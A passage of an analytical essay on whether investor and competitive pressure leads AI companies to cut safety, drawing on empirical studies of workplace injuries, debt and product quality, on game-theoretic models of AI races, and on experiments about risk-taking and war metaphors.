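Injuries were highest at firms that only just met or beat their forecasts, which had the most to gain from a small extra effort. This pattern counts against two other explanations. If bad management caused both weak profits and injuries, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries, and if injuries rose because firms had more work, the firms that beat their forecasts easily should have had the most. Caskey and Ozel did not assign pressure to firms at random, so something else might still explain the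 result, but it would have to be something that was absent both at firms that missed their forecasts and at those that beat them easily.

They also found some evidence of how this happens. Injuries were higher where these firms had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where output per employee had risen. Precautions take time, and tired people make mistakes. Neither explanation requires managers to intend harm. People focus on the target because it is near and definite, while an injury is only a possibility.

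The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raise a firm's insurance premiums more, and among firms that do a lot of business with the government, which often refuses bids from companies with poor safety records. In each case, someone presses the firm to prevent injuries or penalises it soon after they happen.

AI companies have few of these protections. Most of their researchers have no union, although they can leave easily and several have complained in public. No insurer sets a standard premium for a badly tested model. In the best-known dispute over a government contract, the government's pressure worked against safety, since the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting the use of its model rather than for testing it too little.

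Scrutiny from the stock market may also have benefits. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2022) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. Such companies might simply be larger and better run, so the researchers looked at companies that lost an analyst because a brokerage firm closed or merged, a reason unrelated to how they treated their workers. Injury rates at these companies tended to rise afterwards.

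These two results are compatible. An analyst who follows a company for years gets to know it and asks awkward questions, which makes neglect harder to hide, but the same analyst's forecast gives managers a target to meet at the end of the period. More scrutiny can lower injuries on average even if coming close to missing a forecast raises them in a particular year.

Analysts began covering Anthropic when it went public. One at the investment bank Needham set a price target of $150 for shares that the company had just sold at $83. Whether analysts will make Anthropic safer depends on whether they can see its safety work. They can look up how many workers were injured at a meatpacking plant last year and compare that number with another plant's, but no agency publishes how many tests an AI company cut short.

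### Debt, airlines and recalled products

Debt seems to affect safety more consistently than analysts do. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which also used injury records, found that injury rates rose with a company's debt. Rates also rose when cash flow dropped unexpectedly, and fell when extra cash arrived. Injuries substantially lowered the value of the firms, so spending on safety was apparently a good investment, but firms short of money still cut it.

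Economists long suspected the same of airlines. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were followed by more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Crashes are so rare that such figures are always fragile. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, avoided this problem by studying lost luggage and late flights, which happen every day. Quality fell when an airline was in financial trouble and improved once it entered bankruptcy and the court protected it from creditors.

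Because a bankrupt airline is still short of money, that recovery suggests that the pressure of payments falling due causes some of the damage, rather than lack of money alone. If so, a contract that let an AI company postpone its payments during a safety delay might do more good than another promise to be careful.

Similarly, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* that companies with more debt were more likely to have to recall a product, and that their recalls were more serious. Product recalls are a closer comparison to AI than workplace injuries are, because the people at risk are customers.

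Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments resemble debt because much of the money is due whatever happens to sales, although unlike an ordinary borrower Anthropic will get the use of computers in return. The important difference is that the firms in these studies cut safety when they were short of cash, whereas Anthropic has more than it can immediately spend. If cash shortage is the main cause, the studies predict little trouble at Anthropic today and more at OpenAI. If fear of missing a target is the main cause, Anthropic's reserves will not help it much, because the firms that Caskey and Ozel studied did not have to be short of cash to want another cent of earnings.

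### A race with no investors in it

All of these companies had both competitors and investors, so it is hard to tell which put pressure on them. Competition is easier to isolate in science. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Publishing a structure pays no dividend to investors, but the first team to do so gets most of the credit.

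A scientist in this position has to decide when to stop work and publish. Each extra month improves the structure's accuracy by less than the last, and gives rivals more time to publish first. A scientist who is more likely to be beaten therefore has reason to stop sooner. Because important proteins attract more rivals, Hill and Stein expected the most important structures to be the most rushed and the least accurate.

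They could check this because biologists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. The archive also records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the structure, which shows how long the work took between those dates. Hill and Stein used what people already knew about each protein to estimate how promising it had looked in advance. The more promising proteins drew more competitors, and the teams working on them finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures.

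The structures of important proteins might just be harder to solve, which would explain the poor quality but not the speed. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of competition, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, large publicly funded projects set up to solve many structures, with less emphasis on winning races for credit. These groups also worked on promising proteins, but the link between promise, haste and poor quality was much weaker in their work.

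Removing investors from AI companies would not remove the hurry, because people also race for credit and influence, and frontier researchers are ambitious. But scientists who had less reason to care about being first worked more carefully, in the same field and with the same equipment, so what an organisation rewards does seem to matter. That is a point in favour of trusts and public-benefit duties, as long as they change what people inside the company are paid and praised for, and not only the charter.

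A poor protein structure does little lasting damage, however. Another team can solve it again, and the first team's data stay in the archive.

### Harms that a company can pay for

These studies all measure harms that happen often enough to be counted. Hundreds of thousands of people are injured in American workplaces each year, so an economist can detect a difference of 12 percent. Nobody can run the same test on an event that has never happened. If a company doubled the chance of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in five hundred, its record would very likely look the same.

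The harms are also local, and the company usually pays for part of them. An injured worker claims compensation, and a recall costs money and customers. Boeing's 737 MAX is about the most extreme example. The company developed it in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, in most places for well over a year, and the crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. The prospect of such losses did not prevent the crashes, but grounding the planes stopped the harm, and the company still existed and could be sued.

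Neither may be true of the worst AI accidents. Anthropic told investors in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If an accident did $15 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of it, and probably far less, because its shares would fall.

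Caskey and Ozel found that investor pressure had the smallest effect on injuries where companies paid most directly for them, so it ought to do more damage where companies pay for only a small part of the harm. Applying this to AI extrapolates from ordinary workplace injuries to a global catastrophe, and a serious counterargument is that the head of an AI company would be among the victims, along with his children and shareholders, whereas a foreman who speeds up a production line is not usually the one who gets hurt. Whether that fear restrains him depends on whether he thinks his delay would prevent the catastrophe or merely let a competitor cause it.

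## Mathematical models of races: which differences should change behaviour

Economists use game theory to study choices like this chief executive's, in which the best decision depends on what competitors will do. They list each competitor's options and what it gains or loses from each outcome, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. These models help show which of the five disanalogies should change how sensible, self-interested people behave, though they contain no facts about AI companies beyond those the economists put in.

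### A race that happens once

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and otherwise works.

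A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success and so its payoff. If it accepts second place, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays only if

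*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this as min(1, Δ/*e*).

Capability and safety share a scale, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete safety. With that lead, the results are:

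| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

With more teams, the lead is usually smaller. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.4, the average chance of disaster is 35 percent with two teams and 60 percent with five. At an enmity of 1, it is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

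### War, commerce and ruin

One natural reading is that high enmity describes war and low enmity describes commerce. A country that expects to be conquered if it loses might have an enmity close to 1. Its enmity could be above 1 if its leaders would rather see everyone destroyed than the enemy victorious, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. A software company would have a lower enmity because it can usually keep selling software after coming second. On this reading, AI companies should be much more careful than countries at war, and the second and third disanalogies matter a great deal.

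A competitor can have high enmity without hating anyone. If winning is worth *W*, losing to a rival *L*, and a disaster *D*, then enmity is *e* = (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*). Suppose a company would be worth $1.5 trillion if it won, $900 billion if it came second and nothing after a disaster. Its enmity is 0.4. If the company has borrowed so much that coming second would bankrupt it, its shareholders get nothing from either second place or a disaster, and its enmity rises to 1. With the same lead of 0.2, it would accept an 80 percent chance of disaster instead of 50 percent.

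In this model, a firm facing ruin behaves like a country at war. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, also treats enmity as a measure of how desperate a competitor is to win.

The answer changes if the decision-maker expects an AI disaster to kill him and his family. For him a disaster is far worse than bankruptcy, so his enmity is close to zero however much the company owes. Investor pressure therefore resembles wartime pressure most when the people in charge see an AI disaster as just another way for the business to fail.

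Companies can also lower enmity by contract, which countries at war can hardly do. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied a promise by every competitor to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half, and all the companies value the gift as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 0.4 falls to 0.2. The leader in the table would then choose complete safety. If they value the gift somewhat less, enmity might fall only to 0.22, which leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with the world's most powerful AI might be able to ignore the contract.

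### When each release earns money

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams get nothing until the race is over, whereas AI companies earn money from every release. This is one way the fifth disanalogy, iteration, could affect safety. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race with many rounds, in which the fastest competitor earns a little in each round and a large prize at the end. Careless competitors work faster but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Competitors copy those who are doing well rather than calculating the best strategy.

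In one example, each round yields a benefit of 4 and the final prize is 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, and carelessness spreads unless setbacks are very likely. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and careful competitors do better at a moderately high risk of a setback, where carelessness would spread in the shorter race.

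In a short race where careless competitors work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, all of them would be better off if everyone were careful once the risk of a setback passes 33 percent. But careful behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between those figures, competitors copy each other's carelessness and all end up worse off. Han and colleagues got similar results when a setback also hurt the other competitors.

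Revenue from each release should therefore make AI companies more careful than bomb-builders, who had nothing to sell along the way. But if managers expect one company to win a decisive prize within a few years, they are in a short race even if they release a new model every month.

### How a shared hazard weakens caution

The fourth difference is that AI could cause global harm. Suppose three companies are each worth $1 trillion, and a shortcut adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. The expected loss is $30 billion, but the company taking the shortcut bears only $10 billion of it. If finishing sooner is worth $20 billion to that company, it will take the shortcut. If all three do so, each gains $20 billion but has an expected loss of $30 billion. If the catastrophe would also do $15 trillion of damage to everyone else, each shortcut adds an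 expected public loss of $150 billion, which the companies don't count.

The bomb's builders also considered the risk of a global catastrophe. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, and according to Stafford and colleagues some worry remained until the Trinity test. Halting one programme would have removed that danger. An AI company that stops would still face the danger from its competitors, so it has less reason to give up an advantage.

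Competition can lead states to cut corners even when an accident would harm only the state that caused it, as Stafford and colleagues found in one version of their model. Their example is American military aviation in the Second World War, when accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan combines the prize for arriving first and the shared hazard in one model. The model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

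In one model, each company divides its computing power between serving customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research. A company that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent reaches the end of the race after 22 months instead of 18. Its growing computing power lets it make up part of the lost ground.

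The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is capability. The first term is the danger from using a model of that capability, and the second is the danger from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. *S* is safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

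The companies also compete for commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of one in three. A company's payoff is its expected winnings plus the value it keeps even if it loses, discounted for delay and for the chance that a catastrophe destroys everything.

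Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must lower *H* before a company will accept it. Going a month faster saves the company *r*, the monthly discount rate, and improves its odds of the prize by an amount worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Here *N* is the number of companies, *κ* is how much a head start matters, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. But the company's own research produces only one *N*th of the industry's hazard. Multiplying through by *N* gives the hurdle for a month of delay:

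*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

With three companies, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 7.5 percent and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent. If a common rule sets one research share for all three, no company gains on another and the full hazard counts, so the hurdle falls to *r*, or 0.25 percent.

| Arrangement | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
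| Each counts the full hazard it adds, but the prize remains | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but each counts a third of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger due to the prize depends on whether Gan removes the prize before or after making each company count the full hazard. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the prize and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every benefit of speed, including its chance of the prize, were three times as large.

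Gan discounts the future at 3 percent a year, which is low for investors in risky companies. At 20 percent, impatience and uncounted hazard would account for 5 of the 8.3 points in his formula, and the prize for the other 3.3. Investor pressure may therefore work through impatience more than his figures suggest.

### What Gan had to assume

Gan took the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also ran the model with a 25 percent chance, based on another group's forecast. Removing the prize then closes 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so at this lower level of danger the uncounted hazard matters more than the prize.

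He also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and set the value of a head start to make this their best choice. So the calculation can't test whether a head start is really worth that much. It does show that, at his discount rate, impatience and uncounted hazard alone would not make companies race so fast.

For some inputs, no value of a head start makes the 50 percent share an equilibrium. This happens when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because slowing down then also prolongs the time spent with dangerous models, which offsets much of the benefit. It also happens when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Companies would then put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize for being first.

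That second limit matters because surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The surveys covered AI development in general, not a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, so they don't rule the model out. But they make the 75 percent case look like one end of a wide range.

The benefit of delay also depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra months. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would be to go at full speed. People who disagree about pausing AI often disagree about how much researchers would learn.

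### More companies, open research and audits

In Gan's model, two companies put 11 percent of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four companies, the research share rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard depends on the research share but not on the number of companies. If each extra company adds its own hazard, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

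In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about an industry with a fixed pool of resources. Dividing the pool among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

The first difference, that private firms rather than governments make the decisions, therefore matters mainly because there are several firms. A single profit-seeking firm would have less reason to hurry than four competing governments.

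Gan finds that open publication would remove both forces. If every company immediately published its findings on capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of speeding up the research they all share. The industry would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the head start. Open publication would also help foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out of the model, and people who want to misuse AI.

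One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule that binds all three. If it adopts the rule's research share, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* gives a more hopeful account of the work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, when one of three similar companies slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what a losing company keeps, and speed up if it is worth less.

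The White House Accord provides for audits but sets no speed limit. In this model, it leaves the race unchanged because it does not alter the formula for the hurdle. A month's head start gives a company the same advantage whether or not it is audited. Audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies would also raise their research share to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still let each company set its own speed.

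Those shares of 25 and 75 percent leave no computing power for customers. Gan's model leaves revenue out of the companies' payoffs, so they lose nothing when they stop serving customers. Anthropic could not stop serving customers and still pay its suppliers. The need for revenue may therefore limit how much computing power a company can move into research, which is one way investor pressure could slow the race.

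### Safety research that hastens deployment

Stafford and colleagues examine what happens when a technology becomes safer. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can wait, deploy a modest version they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

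In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version immediately if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they can tacitly agree to hold back until they know more. Researchers who reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make each deployment safer but a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting. Reducing it further, from 16 to 5 percent, would help because both states would already be deploying at 16 percent.

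Making a technology safer can lead competitors to take more risks with it, and this problem is worse in commerce than in war. Desperate enemies use the most dangerous version anyway, so making it safer saves lives. Competitors with low enmity hold back because of the danger, so they hold back less when the technology is safer. Gan finds a milder version of this effect. When safety research becomes more productive, companies race faster and lose between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit.

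A competitor who is behind can also be more dangerous than one who is level. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be careful. A state that is somewhat behind, hates to lose and has a fair chance with cruder technology will gamble on it. Armstrong and colleagues instead find that a bigger lead always makes the race safer, because the leader in their model can hold off the second team by giving up enough safety. If Stafford and colleagues are right, outsiders should worry most about an indebted company just behind the leaders.

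### When danger stops a race

Companies might slow down because of the danger itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can each change speed at any time, between 0 and 1. Safety improves at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. There is danger only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety, when a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment.

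A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger of racing to a single number, the effective hazard, and find three cases for companies that start level with safety:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both companies race, and they can't sustain an agreement to slow down.
- If it is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or move forward together at the speed of safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
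- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but moving at the speed of safety is.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety improves faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Each company then gives up less growth by holding back, so a smaller danger justifies restraint. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits. If managers also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would have more reason to slow down. But the result assumes that safety has not fallen too far behind. If it has, the leader may do better to keep racing than to wait for safety to catch up.

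David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, two competitors decide when to deploy, and a catastrophe harms both equally, so that harm cancels out when each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. The worse the catastrophe, the more situations in which both deploy at an expected loss.

The two results differ because a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep the danger from growing by stopping work, while a competitor that expects its rival to deploy anyway can't prevent anything by waiting. Great danger therefore slows a race only among companies that believe their restraint will limit the danger.

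They are less likely to believe it if their rivals can hide what they are doing. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. If safety improves at half of maximum speed and a company can hide its progress for six months, it can gain a lead of three months' full-speed work before its rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, restraint therefore lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. When the danger is low, restraint fails however open companies are, and when the danger is high enough, it can last however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow a company's internal progress so that rivals learn of it sooner. The accord's auditors could do this, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish what they find.

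Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67 percent if everybody does. Teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use the information to compete but not to respond to a rival who breaks an agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information can raise or lower the danger, since competitors who learn they are close may take more risks, while those who learn they are far apart may relax. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for companies that release models every few months and can change course each time.

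### Where real decision-makers may differ

All of these results depend on how the decision-makers value each outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. They object that racing is more dangerous for the winner than these payoffs suggest, and that winning may not bring lasting dominance. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, each side would do better to hold back as long as the other did. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that nuclear arms races fit the dilemma and AI does not. Mathematics can't settle which game the companies are playing, because that depends partly on what their leaders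 believe.

The models mostly assume that competitors agree about the danger. In practice, the head of one company may think his own AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and his rival's has a 30 percent chance. By his estimate, winning the race lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. His rival may believe the reverse, and then both will hurry because each thinks his own victory would be safer.

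A company also contains groups with different preferences. OpenAI's board, for example, fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. A model that assigns OpenAI a single payoff can't predict which group will win the next dispute.

The Manhattan Project fits the simplest model poorly. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader as far ahead as the Americans were of Germany can take every safety precaution without any risk of losing, yet Los Alamos kept hurrying and taking risks. A theorist could make the formula fit by naming another rival or adding a reward for finishing before the Potsdam conference. These choices are easy to make in hindsight, but anyone using such a model to forecast what AI companies will do has to make them in advance.

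## Experiments and first-hand accounts: why people accept risk in a race

In an experiment, the researcher sets the prize and the danger in advance and doesn't have to guess what the competitors stand to gain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of strangers played an online game. Han had earlier helped build the model of a race with many rounds. The participants have a rival and a small prize to win but are not at war, so the results bear on whether people need an enemy before they accept danger.

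### A race for two pounds

Participants played in pairs, each as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and participants who tied split the prize. Everyone who finished also got a fixed £2, and bonuses could not exceed £5.

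Only participants who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the participant had moved unsafely. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had moved unsafely in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

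Even when the risk of a setback could reach 90 percent, a single unsafe move could greatly raise a participant's average score. In a nine-round race, two participants who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that person wins 110.4 points but has a 10 percent chance of losing them, for an average of about 99. The rival gets 8.6. If both move unsafely in every round, they tie again, but each has a 90 percent chance of a setback.

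Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Their two main predictions, registered before they collected data, were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's willingness to gamble would affect how often they made unsafe moves. They measured this willingness by asking each person to choose one of six options, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

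Both predictions failed. Participants chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, whose members moved unsafely 64 percent of the time. Risk may not explain why this group behaved differently from the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent, because 69 percent of the lower-risk group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the higher-risk group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in unsafe moves is too small to distinguish from chance.

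### How much the rival mattered

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are less reliable than successful predictions, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find a few by chance.

The clearest pattern was that participants responded to each other's moves. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had moved unsafely as after the rival had played safe. A participant who moved unsafely half the time after the rival played safe would do so about 70 percent of the time after the rival moved unsafely.

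Some of this apparent copying may come from how participants were paired, because two reckless people playing each other will look as if they are copying even if neither is responding to the other. The researchers' preplanned analysis accounts for this by allowing some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. For participants whose own last move was safe, it puts the odds of an unsafe move about 1.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, compared with 1.9 times in the main analysis. The 1.3 result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rivals probably did influence each other, but by less than the main figures imply.

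The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it was not significant without an adjustment for the participant's first move. For people who had just moved unsafely, the same estimates point the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to move unsafely again, perhaps because habitually reckless people get ahead by taking risks.

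The rules also meant that anyone who was behind risked little by moving unsafely. A participant who did so and still lost kept the extra points and faced no setback, but an AI company in second place would suffer from its own accident just as the leader would.

The experiment has other limits as a guide to AI companies. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas the worst AI accidents would endanger other people too. Every participant had a rival, so the researchers can't say how much of the recklessness came from competition. Participants also weren't told that there was a war.

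Other work helps a little with the missing comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people took more risks when that helped them beat others, and when they were unlikely to win. Hill and Stein found that biologists with less reason to care about being first worked more carefully. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-play games in which races broke out between companies alone, especially when the players running governments left the companies free and ignored the risks. Players in a game about an AI race probably expect to have one, so the games are weak evidence by themselves. Together with the experiment, though, they make it hard to argue that people need a war before they will take risks.

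### What the word "war" changes

Whether war would make people take more chances is a separate question. The obvious way to test this would be to run the same risky race twice and tell half the participants that it was a war. Psychologists have run more modest experiments that change the wording of news articles.

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, gave people a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. One version described a war against climate change, another described a race against it, and a third called it an issue. According to The Conversation, 3,000 Americans took part, and the war and race versions differed only in their metaphors, such as "combat" in the war version and "go after" in the race version. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and more risk than readers of the race version, and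 were more willing to change their own behaviour. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between, so calling the problem a race seems, if anything, to have calmed people. The researchers suggest that talk of war brings death and defeat to mind.

Later studies have found more limited effects. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, tested a war article on 126 Americans. The article frightened both Democrats and Republicans, especially Republicans, but changed attitudes to climate action mainly among Democrats.

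*Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021) describes an experiment from June 2020, just after Italy's first lockdown, in which 202 Italians read six passages about the pandemic and chose between policies. The warlike options included suspending civil liberties and leaving decisions to the government. On a scale from 0 to 18, people who read about a war against the virus averaged 3.37 and the others 3.04, a difference that could easily be chance. Among readers of the war version, those further to the right chose more of the warlike options. *It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!*, which reports three experiments with 1,114 people in Germany and the United States, also found that military metaphors for COVID-19 had little effect. The Americans responded more to the word "struggle".

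Wording alone can therefore make people feel more fear and urgency, but it only sometimes changes the policies they want, and only for some people. None of these researchers measured whether people took more risks, or whether talk of war made them more hostile to a competitor.

The results are also hard to apply to AI. In the climate and pandemic articles, the enemy was the danger itself, so people who felt more urgency became more willing to take precautions. When an American politician speaks of a race with China, the opponent is another country building the same technology. Urgency then becomes a reason to hurry, and a war metaphor might make people less careful about AI.

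In a more relevant experiment, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Centre for the Governance of AI told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles: a nationalist one urging heavy investment to stay ahead, a warning that the race could cause a catastrophic war, or a similar warning that appealed to common humanity. The nationalist article did little to change anyone's views. The plain warning, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent, but the appeal to common humanity, which quoted Stephen Hawking, had no clear effect. This makes it hard to say what people were responding to. And because everyone had read about an arms race, the experiment can't show how the phrase itself affects people.

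News of a rival's weapon seems to affect people's views more than the choice of metaphor does. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it, according to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, without suggesting that a war had begun, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32. The poll surveyed 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

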